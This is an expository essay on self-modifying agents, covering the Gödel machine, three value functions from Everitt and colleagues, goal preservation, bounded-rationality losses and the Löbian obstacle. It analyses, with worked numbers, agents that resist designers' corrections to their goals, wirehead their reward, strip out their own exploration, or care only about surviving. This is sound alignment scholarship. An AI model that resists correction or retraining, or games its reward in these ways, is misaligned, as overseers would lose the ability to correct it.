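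The Gödel machine marks the decision to switch to a new program with a single bit of storage, initially 0. Only one instruction can set this bit to 1 or transfer control to the new program, and it first checks that the proof ends in a theorem of the right form. Since checking and switching take time, the theorem is about a switch at a particular moment, and the instruction aborts the switch if it cannot set the bit before then.

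Schmidhuber expects the Gödel machine to improve itself by a second route. If it will run for 100 years, it might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware from materials in its environment. It would do this through its ordinary outputs, which don't touch the special bit. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring deny that the Gödel machine as defined can predict or control effects on the device that computes it. Schmidhuber may have different hardware in mind than they do. The machine's axioms state how its own memory changes from one cycle to the next, so it could reason about a separate computer that it consulted through its inputs and outputs. But if it physically altered its own processor, the axioms might stop being true.

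Requiring a proof also means passing up good rewrites. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that any automatic check that always reaches a verdict has a similar problem. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise, and the current program scores 0. A new program can run the check on itself, then output 0 if the check accepts it and 1 if the check rejects it. If the check accepts the new program, that program scores 0 and is no improvement. If the check rejects it, the program scores 1, so the check has rejected an improvement.

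So no such check can accept every improvement and nothing else. A randomized check can't either, even if it only has to be right two-thirds of the time. The Gödel machine avoids the contradiction because it guarantees only that the rewrites it accepts are good, provided its axioms are consistent. Moser and colleagues find that a check can be both safe and complete if it runs a limited number of candidates for a limited time and judges them by their scores within that time. But a chain of rewrites can then raise the time-limited score at every step while the true score falls. The agents in the 2016 model avoid this difficulty because they compare policies' expected utilities directly, without having to compute or prove anything.

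*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) considers an agent modeled on AIXI that can change its own code. The environment can read that code but not alter it. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau) also lets the environment alter the code. In the second model, the agent's action includes a description of its next program, and the environment returns the program that will run.

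In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring first define a policy that outputs an action and the next policy, before moving to models in which the environment computes the agent. The policy must produce both outputs within fixed limits on computing steps and memory, or default values apply. It receives only the latest observation, not the whole history, so it can remember something only by writing it into the next policy. Under this definition, a parcel robot that remembers crushing a box has changed its policy. In the 2016 model, it has the same policy and a longer history. The two models use almost the same pairs, but only Orseau and Ring's counts memory as self-modification.

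Hibbard's version is closer to the 2016 one. Each of his policies takes the history and returns an action and the next policy itself, rather than a name for it. His histories leave out the policies the agent chose, so the counting problem does not arise. He assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes policy only for a strict gain. He also leaves the physical machine out of the framework, though he notes that an agent might modify its hardware to compute faster or observe more.

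### The robot at the terminal, as a pair

In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, the robot that patches its own code takes the action (type the patch, patched policy). But the notation also allows choices that a real robot doesn't have. Suppose the robot has three world actions (wait, type the patch, drive away) and two policy names (old and patched). The model then has six possible pairs. In one, the robot waits and becomes patched without touching a key. In another, it types the whole patch into the file that runs it, saves the file, and remains unchanged. A real robot has only three options, because it chooses only what to do with its body, and the cables and software determine which program it runs afterwards.

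The pair also leaves out the time that typing takes. If every keystroke is a step, the robot performs several hundred actions of the form (press a key, old policy) before the patched policy takes effect. The robot changes only when the controller next loads the file, not when a keystroke saves it. By then the robot may be halfway down a corridor, and the model would have to attach the modification to a turn of its wheels.

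Choosing a program's name always succeeds in the model, so a robot that hits a wrong key while typing its new program has to be described as having chosen the name of the botched program. Likewise, the rover that hits a rock has to be described as having chosen the name of whatever its damaged computer will do. Ring and Orseau's model handles these cases better, because the agent only proposes its next program and the environment may return a different one.

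Typing also has side effects. It drains the battery, occupies the terminal and leaves a record in a log. The model can treat these as results of the world action. It cannot represent effects that depend on the patch's content, such as a technician reading the new file and unplugging the robot, because modification-independence excludes them.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, adopt the model and state explicitly that modifications are "orthogonal to actions in the environment". They regard the special actions as a way to study one aspect of embedded agents until a better theory exists. They add that it may not be possible to define what counts as a self-modification for an agent that is part of its environment.

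### Too much power and too much knowledge

Everitt and colleagues admit that their model overestimates agents' ability to modify themselves, since it allows any modification at any time. They defend this assumption as the hardest case. They prove that one kind of agent would make only harmless changes even if it could make any change, so a similar agent with fewer options should be at least as safe. Tětek and colleagues also treat an unlimited ability to self-modify as a worst case, and suggest that an agent in a complex environment might gradually turn a limited ability into an almost unlimited one.

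The defence works only if the agent can keep its current policy. In the full model it always can, because it can combine any world action with that policy. Suppose a Mars rover can reach a valuable sample only by crossing ground that will damage its computer. The sample is worth 8 to a rover that stays intact and 5 to one that ends up damaged, and keeping away is worth 3. In the full model, the rover fetches the sample, keeps its policy and gets 8. The real rover cannot fetch the sample without damage, so it accepts the damage because 5 is more than 3. It ends up with a worse policy than the rover in the model, even though it has fewer ways to modify itself.

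The model also assumes that the agent knows exactly which policy each of its actions will bring about, and the worst-case defence does not cover this assumption. That defence applies to extra options because they give an agent more ways to go wrong, so a safety proof that allows them is stronger. Knowing the effects of its actions helps the agent avoid going wrong, so a proof that assumes this knowledge may not hold for an agent that knows less. Tětek and colleagues let their agents be mistaken about the environment, but even these agents control their own modifications perfectly.

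In the building with forty terminals, one of which holds the robot's code, the delivery robot is about to load the program that sits still onto a terminal picked at random. The robot's future is worth 0 if that terminal holds its code and 9 otherwise. A robot that knows only that it has a 1 in 40 chance of picking its own terminal should expect about 8.8. The ignorant measure gives 9 for every terminal. The realistic measure gives either 0 or 9, depending on which policy name the action contains, which the robot does not know.

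## Would a rational agent want to change its own policy or goals?

If the delivery robot knows which terminal holds its code, it will not use that terminal to load the program that makes it sit still, because a robot that sits still is worth nothing by its present goal. A well-known argument applies the same reasoning to goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. If Gandhi knows what the pill does, he expects that it would lead him to commit murders, and he refuses it because he opposes murder. He would keep the pill away from a stranger for the same reason, so his refusal doesn't depend on any special attachment to his own character.

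Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, gives the example of an AI that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. The AI could rewrite itself to want something else, but it would then make fewer paperclips, so it prefers to keep its current goal.

### The chess robot that refuses checkers

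The computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalized this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many chess games as possible against good players. If someone tried to change the function so that the robot also played checkers, the robot would resist because the change would make it play less chess.

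In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro adds that a system's changes to itself last. A faster search algorithm helps the robot in every later game, but a slight mistake in rewriting its goal does lasting harm too. He therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything. He also expects them to write out their goals explicitly if their designers left the goals implicit in some algorithm, because later versions will make their own changes and can't serve the present goal if that goal is unclear.

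In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the same tendency goal-content integrity and limits it to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. So a chess robot can still drop its plan to master an opening once it finds that the opening loses. Bostrom considers goal-content integrity in some ways more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to care whether any one copy survives, as long as something continues to pursue the goal.

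An agent may want to keep its goal and still fail to. Arbital derives the wish to keep a goal from two conditions, that the agent chooses actions by their consequences and that it understands how its code affects the world. Keeping the goal also takes skill. Suppose the chess robot has two possible rewrites of its search code, and only one of them would preserve its goal. If it can't tell which, it can leave its code alone, which keeps the goal but gives up the improvement, or it can pick a rewrite and risk losing the goal. Gandhi is in a similar position if he doesn't know what is in the pill.

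There are exceptions even for a skilled agent. Omohundro describes an agent whose goal is to maximise the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero, which it can best achieve by rewriting that function. An agent might also delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter. Other agents change their goals to influence how others treat them. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that adds a desire for revenge, even when revenge hurts its other goals, and then shows the change to its rivals, who now have a reason not to harm it. Bostrom imagines an agent that adopts the final goal of honouring its commitments so that others will trust it to keep a deal. In each case the change serves the agent's old goal, so these exceptions follow from the same reasoning as Gandhi's refusal.

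### Three ways to value a change

Gandhi predicts what he would do after taking the pill, and he judges those actions by the values he has now. Everitt and colleagues treat the prediction and the judgement as separate choices in the design of an agent, and define three agents that differ in how they make them. Each agent values an action as the expected score of the coming step plus the discounted value of everything after it:

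Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u′(h′) + γV(h′, π)]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π)]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π′)]

Here h is the history, a is the pair of world action and modification that the agent is considering, and h′ is the history after that action and the next percept. E is the average over percepts according to the agent's belief, and γ is the discount factor. The agent's utility function is u now and u′ after the action. V(h′, π) is the value of continuing under π, the policy that the agent is evaluating, and V(h′, π′) is the value of continuing under π′, the policy that the action picks.

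The ignorant and realistic agents also use u to score every later step. The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have at that step. Everitt and colleagues call it hedonistic because it wants to rate its situation highly at every future moment.

They judge all three agents by the total utility each would actually get on average, as measured by the utility function it started with. This standard reflects what the designers want only if they wrote the right function.

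### The chess agent's sums

The chess agent with the faulty text interface receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move, and its original utility is the latest reward. Suppose it can send both a normal move and the command that sets its utility to 1 in the same step. Honest play earns 0.6 a step on average, careless play earns 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

The weights on successive steps are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Honest play forever is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to all three agents. They disagree about the command:

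| Agent | Whose play it forecasts | Which goal does the scoring | Value of playing on | Value of the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its present policy's | The goal in force at each step | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present policy's | Its present goal | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Realistic | The rewritten agent's | Its present goal | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.5 |

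The realistic agent's sum has two parts because the agent still makes one good move while it sends the command. It plays carelessly from the next step on, and the weights for those remaining steps add up to 9. The designers would agree with this sum, because an agent that sends the command gets 1.5 by the original utility function, whatever it expected to get.

The figure of 0.1 is an assumption about how an agent acts once its utility function always returns 1. That function makes all moves equally good, so it doesn't require bad play. If the realistic agent knew that its rewritten self would happen to keep earning 0.6 a step, it would value the command at 6 and have no reason to avoid it.

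The ignorant agent's tie also depends on the set-up. If the command replaced a move and earned nothing that turn, the agent would value it at 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 and would prefer to play on. It would do so only to avoid losing a turn, and would still see nothing wrong with losing its goal.

### Why the results hold in general

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for each agent. For the hedonistic agent, the proof starts from the maximum score of 1 per step, which means no plan can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ). An agent that switches to the function that always returns 1, and keeps it, reaches that total. Switching is therefore always among its best plans, and is strictly better than any plan that keeps the original function and would sometimes score below 1.

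Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent theorem holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its own later policy. The agent foresees its careless moves but also that it will be perfectly satisfied with them, so better forecasting doesn't solve the problem.

The agent's behavior after the switch is less clear. Everitt and colleagues worry most about an agent that cares only about surviving to keep receiving perfect scores and is hard to stop. They also allow for a milder outcome in which the agent doesn't care whether someone shuts it down, and they leave the exact conditions open. Much seems to depend on how the new function scores futures in which the machine is off. The agent has no reason to stay on if the function returns 1 for those futures as well as all others, but it does have a reason if scoring stops when the machine stops.

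For the ignorant agent, the proof compares two plans that make the same moves but pick different policies at one point. The agent expects its present policy to choose every later move under either plan. Modification-independence means that its beliefs and utility function don't depend on the name of the policy it picked, and Everitt and colleagues limit the theorem to policies that also ignore those names. Every later move, percept and score is then the same under both plans, so the plans have the same value.

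The ignorant agent's indifference to harming itself can be as damaging as a desire to do so, because the agent will accept any harm to itself that comes with a slightly better result elsewhere.

According to the theorem about the realistic agent, if the agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic value function, then every later policy it adopts will act as well as the initial one would have, judged by the original utility function. The proof works forward one step at a time.

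The initial policy's first action is optimal by assumption. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and, along with its next move, picks a new policy that would act suboptimally after one particular reply from its opponent. It could have made the same move and picked its original policy, which would do better after that reply and at least as well after every other. Since the agent believes every reply has some chance of occurring, the original policy is worth more on average. Picking the new policy was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption that the agent has acted optimally so far. So the new policy must act optimally after every reply, and the same argument applies to whatever policy it picks next.

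The margin can be tiny. If the blunder would lose 5 points and the agent expects that reply once in a thousand times, the flawed policy is worth 0.9 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.0045 points less. A perfect optimiser rejects the policy over even this small difference, but an agent that reasons imperfectly might not.

Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly a tautology, because the realistic value function is just a correct estimate of performance. The theorem also shows that good behaviour continues however many times one policy replaces another. The agent's choices can still change, since a later policy can choose differently from the original when two actions are equally good. "Harmless" here means harmless according to the original utility function, which may itself be harmful to people.

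The guarantee also covers only the path that the agent actually takes. Suppose the chess agent opens with a knight. The policy it adopts at that point may contain absurd instructions for games in which it opened with a pawn, because in the model it never reaches those games. But in a machine whose keys stick, like the sculpture that Bang built, the hands might play a move other than the one the policy specifies, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens next.

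### What this adds to Hibbard's proof

Hibbard had already proved a version of the argument in 2012, as Proposition 4 of his paper. He showed that a particular optimal agent, which changes its policy only for a strict gain, never changes it. Suppose some other policy were strictly better after a certain history. It would then have to be strictly better after at least one of the possible next observations. But after that observation, the agent would again pick the best available combination of action and next policy, so no alternative could be strictly better. He concludes that the agent will not change its utility function or discount factor either.

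The rule about strict gains determines how ties between options are broken. Hibbard considers it reasonable because an agent has no reason to make the effort of changing itself if it gains nothing. But with this rule, the proposition establishes only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, and another optimal policy that breaks ties differently might.

Everitt and colleagues point out that the proposition is also true of ignorant agents. The ignorant chess agent values the command and honest play at 6 each. It doesn't understand what the command would do, so it depends on its tie-breaking rule to avoid sending it. If it always stays as it is when options tie, it never sends the command, but if it tossed a coin, it would send the command half the time. The realistic agent needs no such rule, because it values the command at only 1.5.

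The rule also doesn't help when there is no exact tie. Suppose the interface accepts the command only with a certain move, which is worth 0.01 more than any other. The ignorant agent sees a strict gain and sends the command. This can't happen in the full model, where the agent can always keep its goal.

The theorem for realistic agents covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. This makes it more useful for safety than a guarantee that at least one optimal policy won't rewrite the agent badly, because designers may not be able to tell which policy their agent will settle on.

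### The premise that does the work

The proof for the realistic agent works by comparing what would follow from each of two actions and showing that the agent doesn't take the worse one. It would work equally well if the actions changed something other than the agent. Suppose the chess interface has a second bug, a command that leaves the agent's program and goal alone but makes the server replace all its later moves with random ones, which also earn 0.1 a step. The realistic agent values this command at 0.6 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.5, the same as the change of goal, and avoids both for the same reason.

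The other two agents treat the commands differently. The ignorant agent can understand servers, so it values the server command at 1.5, but it values the change of goal at 6. The hedonistic agent values the server command at 1.5, if it keeps its goal, and the change of goal at 10. In this example, whether a command changes the agent or the world matters only to the agents that go wrong. Gandhi reasons like the realistic agent, since he would keep the pill from a stranger as well as from himself.

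However, the realistic agent's forecast has to be correct. In its account of the argument, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* explicitly requires the agent to be intelligent enough to predict that an action will alter its utility function. The 2016 model assumes that the agent meets this condition. A real chess agent would see only a string of characters. If it wrongly believed that the string changed the colour of the board, and the string came with a slightly better move, it would send the string and lose its goal, even with a realistic value function.

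Telling the agent that the string is a self-modification would not be enough either, because some self-modifications are improvements. To reject this one, the agent has to predict that it will lead to worse chess, and if it can predict that, it doesn't need to be told that the string is a self-modification.

The agent also has to choose the best option, not just a good enough one. Arbital's *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think the same way in that respect. A satisficer, which accepts any plan that meets some threshold, approves of building another satisficer but may also approve of building a maximiser, since the maximiser's results would be good enough. It may also accept worse successors. A chess agent that accepts any plan worth at least 1 point would accept the command, which is worth 1.5 points, even if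 it forecast the careless play perfectly and judged it by its present goal.

The model's remaining assumptions rule out the exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom describe. Utility functions can't refer to the agent's own program, so no agent can have the goal of storing a zero in it. Using memory carries no penalty, so the agent has no reason to delete part of a goal. And the world can't respond to the agent's program, so adopting a taste for revenge would not deter anyone.

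Even a realistic agent with perfect forecasts may not play honest chess. Its original utility is the reward it receives, and it might find a way to make the chessboard program report a reward of 1 after every move. If this took effect at the next step, it would be worth 0.6 + 1 × 9 = 9.6 by the agent's present goal, compared with 6 for playing on. Everitt and colleagues say that their result does not cover this case, which they call wireheading. They distinguish it from self-modification because the agent's utility function stays the same while its input becomes false. Omohundro makes a similar point about a robot that stores a count of its wins in memory. The robot can simply increase the count if its goal is to maximize that number, but this achieves nothing if its goal is to win games.

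### Must a rational agent judge by its present goal?

The realistic agent scores the future by its present goal because Everitt and colleagues defined it that way. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires this. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. But in their view, abandoning a goal is never a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has, because the agent hasn't failed while it still has the goal, and after abandoning it, the goal is no longer its own.

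A critic in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replied with a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so leaving it unfinished isn't irrational. The critic says her mistake is deciding not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and needs to keep the goal to get one.

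Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They agree that it would normally be irrational for Marian to make sure she lacks the means she will need tomorrow, for instance by throwing away her brushes. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because then she will never fail at a goal she still has.

This exception is hard to defend. Whether Marian throws away her brushes or lets the goal lapse, the wall stays unpainted, which on the first day she wants to avoid. To treat the two differently, she has to care whether her future self will count the result as a failure. That is a concern about her own future satisfaction, which was not part of wanting a blue wall.

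Another commenter suggested that the paper describes hedonistic agents. Southan disagreed, replying that the argument claims only that abandoning a goal doesn't dissatisfy anything, not that it satisfies anything. Nor does the argument predict that AIs will abandon their goals. On this account, an agent that expects to succeed expects no failures whether it keeps the goal or drops it, so it is indifferent, like the ignorant agent. But if Marian thinks she might run out of paint, dropping the goal is less likely to lead to failure than keeping it. An agent that tried to minimise failures, counted in this way, would give up any goal it might not reach. That is close to what the hedonistic agent does, though Southan and colleagues don't propose building such an agent.

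The theorems show what an agent that disregards its present goal would do, but not whether it is irrational. A commenter in the same discussion defended the prediction that AIs will preserve their goals without claiming that rationality requires it. The commenter argued that people roughly judge the future by their present values, that current AI systems seem to do so a little, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI that doesn't. Southan found this plausible, but noted that it applies to fewer possible minds than Omohundro and Bostrom intended, because it depends on how people build AI. They meant their argument to hold even for a superintelligence unlike anything that exists today.

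### What a stable goal costs

An agent that protects its original goal will also protect any mistake in that goal. Suppose the chess agent's designers decide that it should spend half its time on checkers, which would cut its chess rewards to 0.3 a step from the next move. By its present goal, the change is worth 0.6 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.3, compared with 6 for staying as it is, so the agent would give up as much as 2.7 points to prevent it. Everitt and colleagues list such resistance as a failure of corrigibility, which is an agent's willingness to let people correct it. Their model doesn't include designers who edit the agent, so the resistance here is an inference from how the agent would value such an edit. The agent might still accept the change to avoid something worse, as Omohundro expects such systems to do. If the designers would otherwise switch it off after its next move, refusing is worth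 only 0.6, which is less than the 3.3 it would get by accepting.

Designers who doubt that they can write a good utility function may want the agent to learn one. Everitt and colleagues warn that this can fail if learning works by replacing the original function with better ones. The agent judges each replacement by its current function, so it has a reason to make itself stop learning. Hibbard describes a proposal by Daniel Dewey in which the agent instead has a pool of possible utility functions and weights them according to what it observes. If the weighting rule is part of a fixed goal, new evidence changes the weights without replacing the goal, just as crushed boxes changed the parcel robot's grip without replacing its policy. The agent then has less reason to stop learning, although it will still protect the rule, including any mistakes in it.

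Exploration has a similar problem. An agent that always does what seems best may never discover that its beliefs about the world are wrong. Designers can make it take a random action now and then, or have it use Thompson sampling, in which it picks one plausible hypothesis at random and acts for a while as if it were true. Both usually lower the total the agent expects. If the chess agent makes a careless move one time in twenty, its average falls from 0.6 to 0.575 a step, and its expected total falls from 6 to 5.75. A realistic agent that can rewrite itself therefore has a reason to remove the random moves. There may be an opening it has never tried that would earn 0.8 a step, but because the agent does not know this, it leaves the chance of finding that opening out of its calculation.

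## When do the conclusions about incentives fail?

The proof that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself relies on the agent having unusual advantages. The agent always picks the best option, knows what each option is worth without needing a proof, and lives in a world that responds to its movements but not to its program. An agent that lacks one of these advantages may rewrite itself into something worse, refuse a clearly safe rewrite, or have a good reason to make itself stupid.

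### When the agent makes small mistakes

Tětek and colleagues kept the 2016 model, including the agent's perfect control over its own modifications, and gave the agent one of four flaws. It may choose actions slightly worse than the best, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about what it will observe, or discount the future too steeply. They then asked how much the agent could lose, in the worst case, from some later step onwards, by which point it may have rewritten itself many times. They did not discount this loss for the time before that step.

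The table gives their bounds. The examples use an error (ε) of 0.01 and a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, so a perfect agent earns 10 in total.

| Flaw | Largest loss from step t on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choices | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a limit of 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, about 1 at step 45, 10 from step 67 |
| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at any step |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | About 1.65 at any step |
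| Wrong discount factor | About (2cᵏ − 1)/(1 − c), where c is the correct factor and γᵏ = ½ | About 87 out of 100 at any step, if c is 0.99 |

A delivery robot with a wrong utility function might score two ways of delivering parcels at 0.99 per step when one is really worth 1 and the other 0.98. The robot may then choose the worse one forever, losing 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. Wrong beliefs can do more harm because their errors accumulate over a forecast. If the robot's probabilities are off by up to 0.01 at each step, its forecast of the next 50 steps can be off by as much as 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percentage points.

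Impatience can cause the largest losses. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between getting perfect scores only for about the first six and a half steps and getting them only after that, forever. With the correct factor of 0.99, the first option is worth about 6 and the second about 94.

Those losses can be large, but the bounds on them do not grow as the agent rewrites itself. An agent with a wrong goal, belief or discount factor still picks the best option by its own standard, so the theorem for realistic agents applies with the mistaken standard in place of the correct one. Each new policy is as good as the last by that standard. The agent's worst case is therefore no worse than it would be if the agent could not modify itself.

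An agent that makes slightly suboptimal choices lacks this protection. If its choices only have to be within 0.01 of the best, it may accept the chess policy with the rare blunder, which loses 0.0045 points.

The loss grows because of the way discounting treats postponed mistakes. Let Lₜ be the agent's shortfall at step t, meaning how far its expected total from that step on falls below the best possible total. Some of the shortfall comes from the present move, and the rest comes from later moves, which count for less:

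Lₜ = sₜ + γLₜ₊₁

Here sₜ is the part of the shortfall that the present move causes. If the present move is perfect, sₜ is 0 and Lₜ₊₁ = Lₜ/γ, so the shortfall is larger at the next step. An agent that starts with a shortfall of 0.01 and puts off all its mistakes has a shortfall of 0.011 at step 2, 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45. At step 67 the formula gives 10.5, but the agent can lose at most 10, so the growth stops there.

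Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this worst case. Under the first policy, the delivery robot delivers a parcel and installs the second policy, under which it delivers a parcel and installs the third, and so on through the sixty-sixth. Under the sixty-seventh policy and all later ones, the robot sits still. At step 1, the lost deliveries are worth only 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, just under 0.01, so the first policy is within the permitted error. At step 67, the loss is everything the robot could still have earned. If someone reinstalled the first policy then, the robot would deliver parcels for another 66 steps.

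A single policy that delivered parcels for 66 steps and then sat still would behave identically, and it would also be within 0.01 of perfect at step 1. Tětek and colleagues get a different result for agents without self-modification because they compare the robot with an agent that stays within 0.01 of perfect in every situation it meets, including at step 67. So the rewriting does harm by removing the requirement to stay near perfect at later steps, which sitting still would violate.

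The bound also limits only the average loss. Suppose a robot adopts a policy that works perfectly unless it sees a rare signal at the first step, in which case it sits still forever. If the signal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing, the expected loss is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, which is within the permitted error even though a robot that sees the signal gets no reward from step 2 onward.

How much this matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If a discount factor of 0.9 correctly describes what the designers want, they lose less than 0.01 by their own standard, so it matters little to them. But if they chose a discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, the ruined future is a real loss to them. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With a factor of 0.99 and an error that is the same fraction of the total, the bound reaches its limit at step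 689.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will decline this way. They assume a limit on the size of every error, whereas a real agent might make small errors often and large ones rarely. They expect exponential decline in many realistic models over long periods, but leave testing this to future work. They also don't know whether an agent that understood its own fallibility would be more reluctant to rewrite itself, since its reasoning about its errors would contain errors too.

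Better knowledge of which actions modify the agent would not solve this problem. The delivery robot already knows exactly which policy each action installs, and it can know that the sixty-seventh policy makes it sit still. It chooses the path to that policy because the loss, judged from its current position, is too small to rule the path out. Designers could use this knowledge to impose a stricter rule, such as requiring the robot to always keep its current policy. If that policy is within 0.01 of perfect in every situation, the robot will still be delivering parcels at step 67. However, the rule also prevents every improvement, and it works by changing how the robot chooses, not by giving it new information.

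### When the agent needs a proof

A more selective rule would let an agent change itself only after proving that the change is safe. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine follows this kind of rule. Such a rule is hard to satisfy because the new version will also make decisions by proving things, so the old version has to prove that the new version's proofs can be trusted.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces the situation to two questions. Someone either asks a program whether it would like some chocolate, or shows it the source code of another program and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. The program wins if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those programs accept, and so on. It can consult an oracle that reports whether a statement is provable in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers.

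A cautious program might say yes to chocolate, and accept a successor only if Peano arithmetic proves that the successor wins. Suppose it considers an exact copy of itself. To prove that the copy wins, Peano arithmetic has to prove that the copy will never accept a loser. One loser is a program that always refuses chocolate, so Peano arithmetic has to prove that there is no proof that this program wins. But inconsistent axioms prove everything, including that this program wins, so proving that no such proof exists would also prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. So the program rejects an exact copy of itself, even though the copy would win.

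Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. The theorem shows that any theory that proves "if this theory proves X, then X is true" for some statement X also proves X. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, because it would then prove every statement, including false ones.

The chocolate program can avoid the obstacle by using a weaker test. It could accept any program that provably answers yes to chocolate and provably accepts nothing that the original would reject. An exact copy passes easily. But a successor with better judgement might accept good programs that the original would reject, and the original would then have to reject that successor.

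Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* shows how the obstacle affects an agent that is part of its world. Unlike AIXI, such an agent has to treat its future versions as parts of the environment and work out whether they will behave well. In this model, an action includes both the agent's outward behavior and its resulting internal state, so rewriting itself is an ordinary action, like moving an arm.

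The agent has a fallback action for each observation, such as doing nothing. A second component, which the designers don't fully trust, suggests other actions and supplies proofs that they are at least as good as the fallback. The agent checks each proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the fallback.

Suppose the suggestion is to install a new version with the same design. Its value is

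P(breakdown) × value after breakdown + Σ P(o) × value of the new version's action after observing o

where the sum covers everything the new version might observe. A breakdown means that the boundary between agent and environment has failed, for instance because something has crushed the computer, so that the agent no longer observes and acts as the model describes. If that has a 2 per cent chance and is worth 0.1, and the new version's fallback actions would be worth 0.75 in every other case, the total is 0.002 + 0.735 = 0.737. If the old fallback is worth 0.7, the agent should approve the rewrite as long as it can prove that the new version will do at least as well as its own fallback.

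The new version will take either its fallback action or an action that it has proved to be at least as good. To complete this last step, the old agent also needs the principle that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same consistent theory, the agent can't prove this principle. If the designers add it as an axiom, then by Löb's theorem, the theory proves that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback, so the agent could justify any of them.

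Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger of too much trust with the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will face the same choice at the next step, running the same program. It reasons that its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent does nothing. Its next version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

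An agent that uses ordinary set theory escapes this paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. The agent cannot prove that its next version is trustworthy, so it presses the button itself. Fixing the obstacle just by giving agents more trust in their successors would therefore bring the procrastination back.

One partial repair is a ladder of theories in which each higher theory has an extra axiom stating that whatever the theory below it proves is true. An agent using theory 7 can approve a successor that uses theory 6, which can approve one that uses theory 5. Each rewrite leaves the agent with a weaker theory, and after seven rewrites it reaches theory 0 and cannot justify another in this way.

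Another repair uses an infinite sequence of theories, found by Fallenstein, that prove only true statements. Each theory can prove that the next one's theorems are true for a limited class of statements. These are claims about every time step that a computer can check one step at a time, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by step n" for every n. Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of discounted utility can take this form if the quantities are computable. With a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, everything after the first 66 steps is worth less than 0.01, so each comparison can proceed through finite checks. An agent can then justify any number of rewrites. The claim that someone will eventually press a button doesn't have the required form, because no finite series of checks could refute it.

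The Gödel machine meets the obstacle when it considers a successor that uses the same axioms. It also has trouble proving that a change is strictly better than staying as it is. If it stays the same, it will keep using a proof checker whose axioms it cannot prove consistent. Inconsistent axioms would let the checker approve any policy, and by luck it might approve the best one. Since the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any rewrite is better than staying the same. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, Orseau raises a more practical objection. Levin search, a simpler method, tries programs until one produces the desired result, which already takes exponential time. The Gödel machine also has to search for a proof of each proposition it considers, which Orseau roughly estimates would take double-exponential time. For a problem of size 10, exponential time means about a thousand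 steps, and double-exponential time means a number of steps with 309 digits.

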